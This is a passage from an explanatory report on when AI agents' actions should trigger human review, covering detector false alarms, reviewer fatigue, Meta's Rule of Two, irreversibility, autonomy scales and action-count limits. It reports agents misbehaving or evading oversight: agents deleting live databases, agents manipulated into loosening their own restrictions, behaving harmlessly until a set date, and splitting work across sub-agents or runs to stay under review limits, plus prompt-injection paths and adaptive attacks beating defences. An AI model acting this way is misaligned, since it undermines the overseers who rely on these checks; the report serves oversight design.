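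In exchange, the organisation misses 2.8 harmful calls a day instead of one. Two of these are reversible calls, which the trigger never examines. Staff may be able to undo the damage, but only if they notice it. The result also depends on the assumptions. If only 4 of the 10 harmful calls were irreversible, the trigger would miss 6.4 a day. If the detector fired on 5% of the harmless irreversible calls because they looked more suspicious, it would raise about 400 false alarms and precision would fall below 2%.

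Assume again that a review costs $6 and averts 90% of the loss. The narrow trigger then pays for itself if a harmful call costs more than about $81 on average, and the broad one if it costs more than about $7,400. Compared with the narrow trigger, the broad one catches only 1.8 more harmful calls for about 9,900 more reviews. Even for a bank, the extra reviews are worthwhile only if those additional harmful calls would cost at least about $37,000 each. They will probably cost less because they are reversible.

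A detector's precision in a test can overstate its precision in deployment. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for the moment when an agent gives in to a request to leak information, and 24% of the calls the detector flagged were real leaks. Its precision would be much lower in ordinary use because, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out, harmful cases are far more common in such tests than in deployment.

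False alarms are a bigger problem when they stop the agent than when they hold up one call, because they add up over a run. If each harmless call has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, a harmless run of 100 calls has a 63% chance of at least one. In practice, alarms tend to cluster, so fewer runs are affected. In *Pre-Crime for Agents*, a false-alarm rate of 5% per call would have affected 69% of runs if the alarms were independent, but the actual share was 59%. Because that is still a large share, the paper recommends setting a stricter cut-off per run if an alarm stops the agent.

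*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* argues that the number of cases people can review determines the acceptable false-alarm rate. An organisation able to review 200 calls a day could tolerate a rate of about 0.02% in the example above. Some detectors cannot reach a rate that low, because they give their highest score to too many harmless cases. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports this problem in a detector that warns when an agent is likely to fail. With false alarms limited to 10%, the detector raised no alerts in 25 of 48 experiments, though it caught 84% of failures in its best case. A manager who sees no alerts could easily conclude that the agents are working well.

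### Combining properties

A rule can require two properties together (AND) or fire when either one is present (OR). Suppose the organisation has two triggers with independent errors, and each catches 90% of harmful calls and fires on 1% of harmless ones.

| Rule, applied to all 1,000,000 calls | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.09% |
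| Both must fire (AND) | 8.1 | About 100 | 7.5% |
| Either may fire (OR) | 9.9 | About 19,900 | 0.05% |

Requiring two triggers to both fire (AND) reduces false alarms but increases misses, while requiring only one of them to fire (OR) does the reverse. Anthropic's auto mode uses AND, blocking an action only if both a quick check and a slower check flag it. Anthropic found that adding the slower check reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. Misses rose from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the software correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

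The figures in the table are too optimistic if the properties overlap. If half the harmless calls that set off one trigger also set off the other, requiring both (AND) leaves about 5,000 false alarms instead of 100. Properties with a common cause will often overlap like this. An agent with many permissions, for example, probably also has many tools and makes many kinds of calls.

*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) measured how much two AI checkers' errors overlapped when they sorted 82,332 cases by urgency. Each was wrong in a little under 20% of cases. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, 3.5 times the 3.8% expected if their errors had been independent. Triggering review only when the checkers disagreed would have missed 57% of the system's errors, because the checkers agreed in those cases.

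Overlap also makes combining triggers with OR less useful. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that each further signal of a similar kind adds less information but still adds false alarms. Two triggers may, for example, catch the same frauds but flag different innocent payments. Before adding a property, an organisation can count the harmful cases in its logs that the existing trigger missed and the new property would have caught. If harmful cases are too rare for this, it can at least combine properties of different kinds, such as a permission and a change in behaviour.

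### How many alarms reviewers can handle

The arithmetic so far assumes that a reviewer recognises a harmful action when an alarm points to it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that puts this in doubt. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, which asked them to approve its actions. In each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

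Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with its own software, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less at stake than people working on their own projects. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the decline over time comes from comparing different people. In ordinary use, however, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This suggests that people examine an agent's proposals when the decision is substantial enough.

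If a review takes three minutes, the broad trigger in the earlier example creates about 500 hours of work a day, enough for more than 60 people. The narrow trigger creates a little over four hours, which one person could handle. But it raises 87 alarms a day, and Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 requests. A reviewer who did no better than those testers would block about one action a day at best from the 7.2 true alarms. A specialist who does nothing else would presumably do better, but might not catch all seven.

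More alarms can make a system less safe. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the safest policy was to send 64% of actions to the reviewer, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action let 57% through. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. These results depend on Turan's assumption about fatigue, which no study of real reviewers has confirmed in this form. Anthropic's testers also got worse over time, but they did poorly from the start, so it is too generous to assume that a fresh reviewer makes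 no mistakes.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer based on the risk of the cases. When alarms exceed that limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Reid and colleagues also recommend planting known errors among the cases to measure how many the reviewers catch. A useful estimate requires a fair number of planted errors, because if reviewers catch 40 out of 50, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

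*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that reviewers should rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they keep the skills needed to judge it. They should also not benefit personally from approving an action, so a clerk with a backlog of invoices is a poor choice for reviewing the invoice agent's payments.

Another remedy is to make false alarms less disruptive. When Anthropic's software blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, and a person is needed only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This leaves people with fewer cases to examine, although the software's decisions are not reviews in the sense used here.

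### How a measure decays once it counts

Schuett and colleagues found broad agreement that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose an organisation finds that most harmful runs in its records were long, so it requires a review after 30 actions. Teams that dislike the interruptions split their work into runs of 29 actions, or write a script that supplies the required human input. The logs now show fewer long runs and fewer alarms, but the agents are doing the same work. The organisation observed the link between length and harm in records from a time when nobody had a reason to keep runs short.

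People may also avoid a trigger because it is a nuisance, and frequent false alarms give them more reason to do so. Anthropic found that almost half of active command-line users of its coding agent had created rules allowing it to run certain commands without asking, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Reviewers can also distort a measure. If a manager judges them by the number of cases they close, they can raise that number by approving cases without reading them.

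The same thing can happen when developers train a model. If a monitor's score is part of the reward, training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, including harmful behaviour that the monitor misses. *CURA* (2026), which presents a failure detector for agents that operate computers, warns that this would turn the monitor into an "evasion curriculum". Its detection rates come from agents that had not been trained against the detector, so those rates may not hold for agents that have been. Reid and colleagues likewise advise developers to keep safety monitors' scores out of training rewards.

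Some signs of gaming are easy to look for. If many payments fall just below the cut-off, or many runs end one action short of it, people are probably adapting to the rule. An organisation can also review a random sample of cases that did not set off the trigger. If 10 calls in a million are harmful, a daily sample of 1,000 would include a harmful call only about once every 100 days. But the same sample could reveal within a day or two that a team is splitting its payments to stay below the cut-off, if the practice is common.

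## Which properties can be read from how an agent is set up?

A company can inspect an agent's set-up before the agent starts work, so a trigger based on the set-up can prompt a review before the agent causes any harm. Six features of the set-up can lead to harm in clear ways. An outsider with access to the harness and a test copy of the company's systems could check all six.

| Feature | Harm it can lead to | How an outsider could check it |
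|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | The agent does damage that its job never required it to be able to do | List its tools and credentials, then try a forbidden action in the test copy |
| Untrusted input | An attacker redirects the agent through text it reads | Trace each source of text to everyone who can write to it |
| Sensitive data | The agent leaks or misuses records | See which records its login opens, and search its files for exposed passwords |
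| Irreversible actions | Nobody can put a mistake right | Carry out the action in the test copy and try to undo it |
| Memory across sessions | False or malicious text keeps affecting later work | Plant a harmless marker in one session and look for it in the next |
| Power to start other agents or change its own instructions | The agent escapes limits that a reviewer relied on | Look for a cap on new agents, and try to make the agent edit its settings |

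### Tools, inputs and data

*ROPE* (2026), a paper on defending agents against planted instructions, divides tools into state-changing and read-only. A tool is state-changing if it alters something outside the agent's own working text or sends data out of that text, for example by paying, emailing or editing a file. All other tools are read-only.

Outsiders can do some of this sorting without a company's help. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 publicly available tools built for the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting tools to agents. Tools that act, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Such figures could show a regulator that payment tools are spreading, but not whether a particular company's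 agent needs a review.

A list of tools can also understate what an agent can reach. Stein notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with an access token. Removing the dedicated tool would leave the other two routes open. A reviewer also needs the list of credentials, and should assume that an agent with a browser or the ability to run code can do anything those credentials allow.

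*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) treats instructions from the developer and the user as trusted input, and whatever the tools return as untrusted input. The model receives both as one stream of text, so it can treat a stranger's text as an instruction. Prompt injection attacks exploit this. The invoice agent's emails are obviously untrusted, but so are the notes in its order records if suppliers can fill them in through a website.

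The attacker does not need to give an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) explains that an agent must read data to make decisions, so false or slanted data can change those decisions. An email might give a convincing account of a merger and a new bank, and a filter for hidden commands would miss it. The paper also describes leaks that happen even when every tool call matches what the user wanted. For example, a clerk might ask the invoice agent to send a supplier its order history, and the attached file might also contain another supplier's bank details.

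### Memory and changes to the set-up

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of agents in healthcare, recommends giving an agent no memory of earlier conversations where they would not help, because this removes one way of manipulating the agent. Without that memory, the invoice agent would not know that a supplier disputed last month's bill unless someone had entered the dispute in the company's records. Relying on the records might be an improvement, since a clerk can read and correct them.

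An agent that can rewrite its own settings can invalidate a review's conclusions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a coding agent that attackers could manipulate into loosening its restrictions, and recommends making such settings impossible for the agent to change. The ability to start other agents causes a similar problem, because limiting one agent's actions restricts little if that agent can pass the work to others.

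People also change settings. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes an agent that audits a group of healthcare agents by searching for exposed passwords, checking file permissions and comparing security settings across machines. This auditor has elevated access, so it needs at least as much review as the agents it audits. A dated record of every version of an agent's prompts, tools and model is simpler, and *Why Trust Your Agent?* also recommends it. An outsider can use the record to see whether any of these have changed since the last review.

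### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns three of these features into a single trigger:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent should have at most two of the three properties. If it needs all three, it should not operate autonomously, and a human must approve its actions or the company must have another reliable way to validate them. A new session begins with a fresh context window, which no longer contains the earlier text.

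The rule is based on the path an attack has to take. A malicious email reaches the agent (A), the agent opens private records (B), and it sends them to the attacker (C). Removing any one of these steps blocks the attack, even if the email deceives the model. This matters because attempts to detect malicious text have been unreliable. *The Attacker Moves Second*, discussed in *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025), tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The original reports gave attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

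The invoice agent has all three properties. The company could remove any one of them, at very different costs.

| Property removed | What the company would change | Cost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: untrusted input | The agent reads only emails from verified suppliers | A clerk handles new suppliers and unknown senders | An attacker takes over a verified supplier's mailbox |
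| B: sensitive access | The agent loses the order records, bank details and payment system | It can acknowledge emails but cannot match or pay invoices | It sends suppliers false or misleading replies |
| C: changes and outside communication | A clerk confirms every payment, email and change to the records | The clerk's time, and delays when nobody is at work | The clerk approves without reading |

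Removing B would leave the agent with almost nothing to do, because the payment system is itself a sensitive system. Removing A would preserve most of the savings, but the company would have to treat its suppliers as trustworthy, and a supplier can be dishonest or careless with its passwords.

Removing C is probably the most practical choice, but having a clerk approve payments is not enough, because an agent that can still send emails freely could send bank details to a stranger. If the clerk also had to approve emails, and each of 150 invoices a day led to one payment and one email, approvals at a minute each would take five hours a day. Meta allows messages to trusted recipients without approval, so restricting emails to addresses already on file could halve that time.

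The company might instead split the work between two sessions. One would read the email and extract the supplier number, invoice number and amount, and the other would match these to an order and pay. The second session would still have to treat those values as untrusted, because an attacker may have chosen them. Passing on three short fields is safer than passing on the whole email, but the amount could still be false. Memory across sessions would weaken the separation further, because false details the agent remembered could reach the second session.

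An agent's configuration can also change partway through a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that first browses the internet without access to internal systems, then gains that access after permanently losing its ability to communicate. A reviewer would have to confirm that the agent cannot restore that ability.

### Where the rule falls short

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, earlier proposed a similar test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The trifecta is private data, untrusted content and external communication, and it covers only data theft. He welcomed Meta's rule because it also covers agents that change things, but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without access to private data or systems, and an exception for this pair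 would make the rule less simple.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without B can therefore change only things that matter little to its user's security, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose an agent with no private data reads public comments and can post on a company's public web page. It has two properties, or three if someone considers the page sensitive. A company that wants to avoid a review has a reason to decide that the page isn't sensitive. Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice available until there is a reliable defence against prompt injection.

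Meta acknowledges that a design can follow the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without thinking. The rule also does not address agents' own mistakes or excessive permissions. One of Meta's hypothetical examples is a coding agent that can change live company systems but reads only text from trusted authors. It complies with the rule but could still delete the wrong database without any attacker involved.

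### Irreversible actions

Stein cites real cases in which agents deleted live databases by mistake. The ability to take irreversible actions should therefore trigger review on its own, whether or not the agent reads untrusted text.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the systems and procedures around it as well as the action itself. Deleting a record is reversible if the company has a recent backup and someone knows how to restore it. A payment may be reversible for a few hours. An email can't be taken back, though a second email may correct it. A useful trigger would specify how long the company has to undo an action and how much it must be able to recover. An outsider could then test a claim that deletions are reversible by asking staff to restore a deleted record in a test copy of the system.

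The easiest ways to avoid this trigger also make the agent safer. If the company holds each payment for a day, or keeps the old value whenever the agent changes a record, fewer actions are irreversible and fewer need review. Holding payments only helps if somebody checks them for mistakes during that day.

Irreversibility is harder to judge from outside the deployment. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, but it estimates how common irreversible actions are by having its model classify individual tool calls. It cannot tell whether the financial trades its model orders are real or simulated.

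### Scoring autonomy from code

A reviewer can also look for signs of autonomy in the code that runs the agent. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this with AutoGen, a free software framework for building agents. They chose five attributes, defined three levels of autonomy for each, and listed the settings in the code that indicate each level. Three researchers then scored ten AutoGen applications without running them.

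In the table below, agreement runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete).

| Attribute | What the highest level of autonomy means | Applications at that level | Agreement between researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | It can reach both the internet and the computer it runs on | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Exchanges between agents have no set end | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
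| Human in the loop | It never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Observability | It keeps no logs | None | 0.47 |

Agreement was lowest on what the agent can do, the property most directly related to harm. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can write their own tools or add other frameworks, so the relevant code may not be where a reviewer expects it. Agreement was better on human involvement, which AutoGen controls with a setting that can be "always", "terminate" or "never".

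Even an agent set to "always", which asks for human input after every step, may carry on without it after a delay if the developer has also set an automatic reply. In some applications, one agent talks to the user while others work without any human input. AutoGen also has an extension that can let an agent create further agents without limit. An application running inside a container, a sealed-off environment that protects the computer, can still have internet access by default, so a container would protect the invoice company's server but not its bank account.

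Inspecting code takes few resources and cannot cause harm, since the agent never runs. Most of the developers kept AutoGen's defaults, so inspection also shows how much default settings matter. But it does not show how the agent adapts to unfamiliar situations, how users respond to it, or what happens when an outside service changes. The study covers ten applications built on one framework, so it shows that the method is feasible, but not that its scores predict harm.

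### Profiles and user roles

Two other frameworks describe agents more broadly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate an agent from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

- **autonomy**, its capacity to act without outside direction or control;
- **efficacy**, its power to affect its environment, combined with how much that environment matters;
- **goal complexity**, how far it can break down a difficult goal and balance the parts;
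- **generality**, the range of tasks it can handle.

The result is a profile instead of a single score. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score 3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy because it can't affect anything outside the game, while Claude scores 3. A trigger based only on autonomy would treat them the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for agents with little autonomy and continuous monitoring for highly autonomous ones. Like Stix and colleagues, they recommend regular reassessment.

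The efficacy scale fits software agents awkwardly. It distinguishes simulated environments, "mediated" ones where humans carry out the agent's suggestions, and physical ones. An agent that pays invoices itself doesn't clearly belong in any of the three, because it moves real money without a human intermediary or a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that measuring their dimensions consistently needs further work.

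Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. For the invoice agent, the clerk could have any of these roles:

1. As an operator, the clerk plans the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the clerk shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the clerk gives advice while the agent plans and does the work.
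4. As an approver, the clerk hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs consent for an important action.
5. As an observer, the clerk can read the logs and switch the agent off, but nothing else.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has adopted these levels to sort organisations' own agents by risk. A rule that uses them must name the scale, because Lassiter and Bent list them beside another scale on which the AI, not the user, is the consultant at level 2 and the collaborator at level 3. The rule must also specify that the user is human. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system, so an agent could otherwise count as having an approver when no person is involved.

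Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed, so it would work as a configuration trigger.

Feng and colleagues suggest determining the level by running the agent on test tasks without a user, then increasing user involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate. This partly measures capability, since a weak agent that needs frequent help and a strong one designed to ask often could end up at the same level. The levels can also exaggerate differences in risk. In Feng and colleagues' example, one agent can earn money alone and another needs a single approval to do so. If the user readily gives that approval, the risks are similar.

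### Facts and judgements

An agent's set-up shows whether its login opens the payment system, and two people who test this should get the same answer. The set-up also shows who can write to a mailbox, whether memory survives between sessions, whether the agent can edit its settings, and which actions wait for approval. It doesn't show whether the person approving those actions pays attention.

It takes judgement to decide whether data is sensitive, a sender is trustworthy or an action is important. A company can make these judgements once, in writing, by listing its sensitive systems and trusted senders. Anyone checking an agent then only has to consult the lists, and a regulator who disagrees can challenge them. This would also settle most disputes about how many of Meta's three properties an agent has.

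Choosing among the five user roles takes judgement as well as facts about the agent's setup. If the invoice agent needs approval for payments but can send emails without it, the clerk is an approver for payments and an observer for emails. Giving the whole agent one level means deciding which type of action matters more, so a trigger should apply to each type separately.

Goal complexity and generality would make poor configuration triggers, because they mostly describe what an agent can do. Stein notes that goal complexity depends on the underlying model, its memory and how much text it can take into account, rather than on its tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating goal complexity by how long people need for the same tasks, the kind of measurement METR struggled to make for GPT-5.6 Sol.

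Only some people can see how an agent is set up. Anthropic estimates that 80% of tool calls on its public API come from agents with at least one safeguard, and that 73% have a human involved in some way. It used its own model to classify each call from the information available, so the estimates may miss approval steps on the customer's side. The company running the agent and any auditor it lets in can check the set-up directly, so a configuration trigger should require them, rather than the model's developer, to measure it.

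## How long may an agent act before someone must look?

Inspecting an agent's set-up shows what it may do, but not how much it will do before a person looks at its work. If the invoice agent can pay small bills alone, it might pay three or three hundred before a clerk reads the log. A limit on autonomous runs caps that number in advance.

Osogami wants regulators to require such limits. He is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, so his safety standard is far stricter than an invoice department needs. A company could still apply his rule to smaller harms, but it would run into many of the same problems.

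### Why count actions?

Osogami accepts that training compute is a fairly good guide to the risks of most existing language models, but argues that an agent's ability to plan comes increasingly from inference, the computation a model performs while people use it. He would therefore keep training compute as only one part of a wider set of rules.

Regulators could limit inference compute instead, but Osogami gives four reasons why this would not be enough:

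- Researchers know less about how performance grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the relationship varies with the task, the model and the search method.
- Several people can run the same agent on the same problem. Each run may stay within the limit, but with more runs it becomes more likely that one will find a dangerous shortcut.
- It is often unclear where one run ends, because an agent can store its results for another run to use.
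- An agent that keeps learning can train its model to produce a successful plan in one step, so that next time it needs very little computation.

He prefers to count actions because actions affect the world. Much research on AI safety instead asks whether an action is safe in a particular state of the world. That works in a simple simulation, where researchers can list every state. Nobody can list every state for an agent on the internet, and nobody knows which features of the world would warn of a catastrophe. By contrast, people design the list of actions available to an agent, and the agent's software can record each one.

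Osogami therefore asks whether a sequence of actions is safe when it starts in any state that would normally occur without the agent. He concedes that this may seem too cautious. He argues that an agent can bring about more outcomes, including dangerous ones, when it can take more actions, but he does not claim that every longer sequence is more dangerous.

### The T − 1 rule

Osogami calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if that risk is very low. An agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable. If people then use sequences of T actions for some time without trouble, they can treat those as strongly acceptable and allow T + 1.

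The mathematics behind the rule relies on danger growing gradually. Let g be the unknown danger of a sequence of actions, where 0 or less is acceptable. Suppose one more action raises g by at most 1. If g is −1 or less for every sequence of T − 1 actions, it will be at most 0 after another action, which is still acceptable.

Osogami would jointly count the actions of agents that work together. If one agent passes its results to two others, their actions form a branching tree, and more complicated exchanges form a graph. A graph of N actions is acceptable once all graphs of N − 1 actions are strongly acceptable. A central controller can keep this count, while agents without one would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance.

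A regulator would receive three filings from the developer or deployer before deciding whether to allow the agent:

| Filing | What it contains | What the invoice company might submit |
|---|---|---|
| Action space | The actions the agent may take on its own | Read emails, look up orders, write to suppliers, pay invoices up to $500 |
| Autonomy limit | The longest run allowed before a human must intervene, and how to measure it | 30 actions, counting emails and payments only |
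| Safety evidence | Records and tests of shorter runs | Six months of logs from runs of up to 29 actions |

The first filing might rule out many current agents. Osogami considers an agent unfit for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each one is safe. Eight of the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues scored could run any code, which makes such a check very difficult.

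Osogami suggests that the agent track its own actions and shut down when it reaches the limit, with legal penalties for companies that evade the rule. He lists reliable halting as an open question. It would be safer for the harness to count the actions and stop the agent, because this doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

### Does safety at T − 1 tell us about T?

The rule resembles mathematical induction, but each step needs new evidence. If runs of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, it follows only that runs of T actions are acceptable, a weaker conclusion. Someone has to show that runs of T actions are strongly acceptable before the agent can go further. Without that evidence, small risks add up. If each extra action adds a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, no single extension looks alarming, but a run of 1,000 actions carries about a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster.

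That evidence is hard to collect. If a company observes n independent runs without a disaster, the true disaster rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that the risk is below one in a million, it would need about three million clean runs at each new length. The rule also refers to all sequences, and their number grows quickly with length. With ten possible actions, there are 100,000 sequences of five actions and a million of six. Osogami also warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a predetermined date, in which case a clean record up to that date would not show that the agent is safe afterwards.

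Danger may also appear suddenly. Suppose an invoice fraud takes four actions: the agent opens an email, finds the supplier, replaces the bank details and pays. A company that stopped every run after three actions would never see a fraudulent payment, however many runs it recorded. It might then conclude that four actions were acceptable.

The three-action runs were already unsafe, because they left false bank details in the records for the next run to use. Osogami's assumptions exclude this case by requiring a run of N − 1 actions to end in a state from which any single further action is safe. But the company has to inspect its records to check that, and Osogami chose to count actions because the state of the world is hard to observe. An invoice department can inspect a few bank details, but nobody knows what to inspect for existential risk.

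Osogami acknowledges that his assumptions need empirical support and do not hold for every set of actions, and he presents the rule as a baseline for further research. The rule is still useful as a cautious way to extend an agent's freedom. A company could raise the limit from 10 actions to 20 and then to 40, each time checking both what the agent did and what it left behind.

### What should the limit count?

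Suppose the invoice agent handles 40 invoices overnight, sending one email and making one payment for each. The measured amount of work depends heavily on the unit used. The figures below are invented.

| Unit | Amount | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 400 | The harness can count them automatically | Reading an order counts as much as paying |
| Actions with outside effects | 80 | Closer to the harm | Someone has to decide which actions qualify |
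| Actions weighted by irreversibility | 12 points | A risky action uses up more of the limit | The weights are judgements |
| Clock time | 50 minutes | Anyone can measure it | It depends on speed, waiting and the number of agents |
| Time a human would need | 10 hours | A faster model doesn't change it | Someone has to estimate it |

A count of all actions is the easiest measure to compare with actual use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Novices' prompts typically led to about five actions and experts' to about 12.

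A limit of ten actions would therefore interrupt experts more often than novices, although experts' sessions were more likely to succeed. Successful sessions may still be unsafe, but these figures are no reason to treat a longer run as a sign of trouble in itself. The study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so it leaves out the runs that most need a limit, those with nobody present.

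A count of actions also depends on how the developer divided the work among tools. If one tool pays a single invoice and another pays a whole list, 40 payments may be 40 actions or one. A command to run a program counts as one action even if the program changes thousands of records. Counting payments or changed records is better than counting tool calls.

*The Controllability Trap* (2026), a framework for military agents, proposes scoring each action from 0, for fully reversible actions such as reading a database, to 1, for fully irreversible ones such as authorising the release of a weapon. The agent must pause for human authorisation when the total reaches a budget set by the commander. In the invoice example, an email might score 0.1 and a payment that the bank holds for a day 0.2, which gives 12 points for the night. With a budget of 3, the agent would have to pause after ten invoices.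 The company could double that number by halving the scores, so a reviewer should check the scores as well as the total.

The time a human would need is a better guide to the size of a job, but it has to be estimated. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled individual users of Codex, its coding and work agent, had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. A language model made these estimates, and OpenAI describes them as directional rather than exact. A trigger would measure the size of a user's request in human working time, the same unit METR's time horizons use to measure what a model can do.

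The time a task would take a person can also differ greatly from the clock time it takes with AI. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex's public code and used language models to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate exceeded 24 hours for 8% of contributors' working days. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, partly because engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

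Some proposals use several units together. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that manage computer networks, combines the cost of each call, the amount of text processed and clock time. It also describes agents that stop when they lack the evidence they need or keep making contradictory observations. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) would limit autonomy by money, risk and human attention, so an agent might have to stop because nobody has time to review its work. Including human attention is sensible because a limit on runs achieves little if nobody does the reviews it requires.

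### The clock can run slow or fast

Anthropic points out that faster models shorten a run without reducing the work. One of its products has a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If a run consists entirely of generating output, 45 minutes of work would take 18, and a 30-minute trigger would no longer fire.

Many runs also involve a lot of waiting. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a night in which his agents built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours. The model was working for only about 3.8 of those hours (26%), so a model 2.5 times as fast would have shortened the night by only about 2.3 hours. This is one developer's experience, but it shows why a company can't tell from a model's speed alone how much work an agent will do within a time limit. Another agent approved the agents' plans, so those approvals would not reset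 the time limit under a rule that requires human input.

Elapsed time is an even less reliable measure when agents work in parallel. Blahunka's agents built one feature at a time. Four agents working in parallel might have built all 11 in about four hours, and someone would still have had the same number of changes to check. A rule could instead add up the time of all the agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) did this for Codex in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, leaving out any gap of more than 30 minutes because the agent was probably paused or waiting for the user. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee using Codex had 2.5 hours of agent work. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock.

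Such heavy use is unusual outside OpenAI. About two-thirds of Codex users with organisational accounts never ran two agents at once during the week Johnston and colleagues examined, while 28.6% of users at OpenAI ran five or more at some point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. These totals show how much work can accumulate for each person who might review it, even if every run is short, but they don't show how long any one agent ran without human input.

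### Splitting a task

Suppose a company requires a review once an agent has taken 30 actions, and a job takes 120. One agent could take 20 actions and start five others that take 20 each, completing the job without any agent reaching the limit. If the company instead counts the actions of all six together, as Osogami proposes, the thirtieth action triggers a review.

An agent can also split a job over time. It might save an unfinished plan to a file and stop after 29 actions, so that a new run can continue from the file. Two of Osogami's objections to limiting inference compute therefore also apply to his own measure: several people can divide a job between separate runs, and stored results make it unclear where a run ends. Counting the runs together solves this only if the records show that they belong together.

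The model's developer often can't establish this, as Anthropic's difficulty in linking its customers' requests shows. The company running the agents is better placed to do so, because it can give each job an identifier that passes to every sub-agent and later run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns a similar duty to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents, including when the agents work across several organisations.

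The rule should also specify what restarts the count. If any human input restarts it, a clerk can type "continue" every 29 actions without reading anything. The count should restart only after a reviewer has examined the log and recorded a decision. Dividing a job into parts then no longer evades review, because a reviewer examines each part.

A company can avoid some of these problems by limiting total effects instead. For example, it could require review once its agents together have paid $20,000 in a day, or $5,000 to any one supplier. It then doesn't need to know which payments belong to the same job. Such a limit would catch many small payments to a fraudster's account but not a plan that used several accounts over several weeks.

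### How long people let agents run

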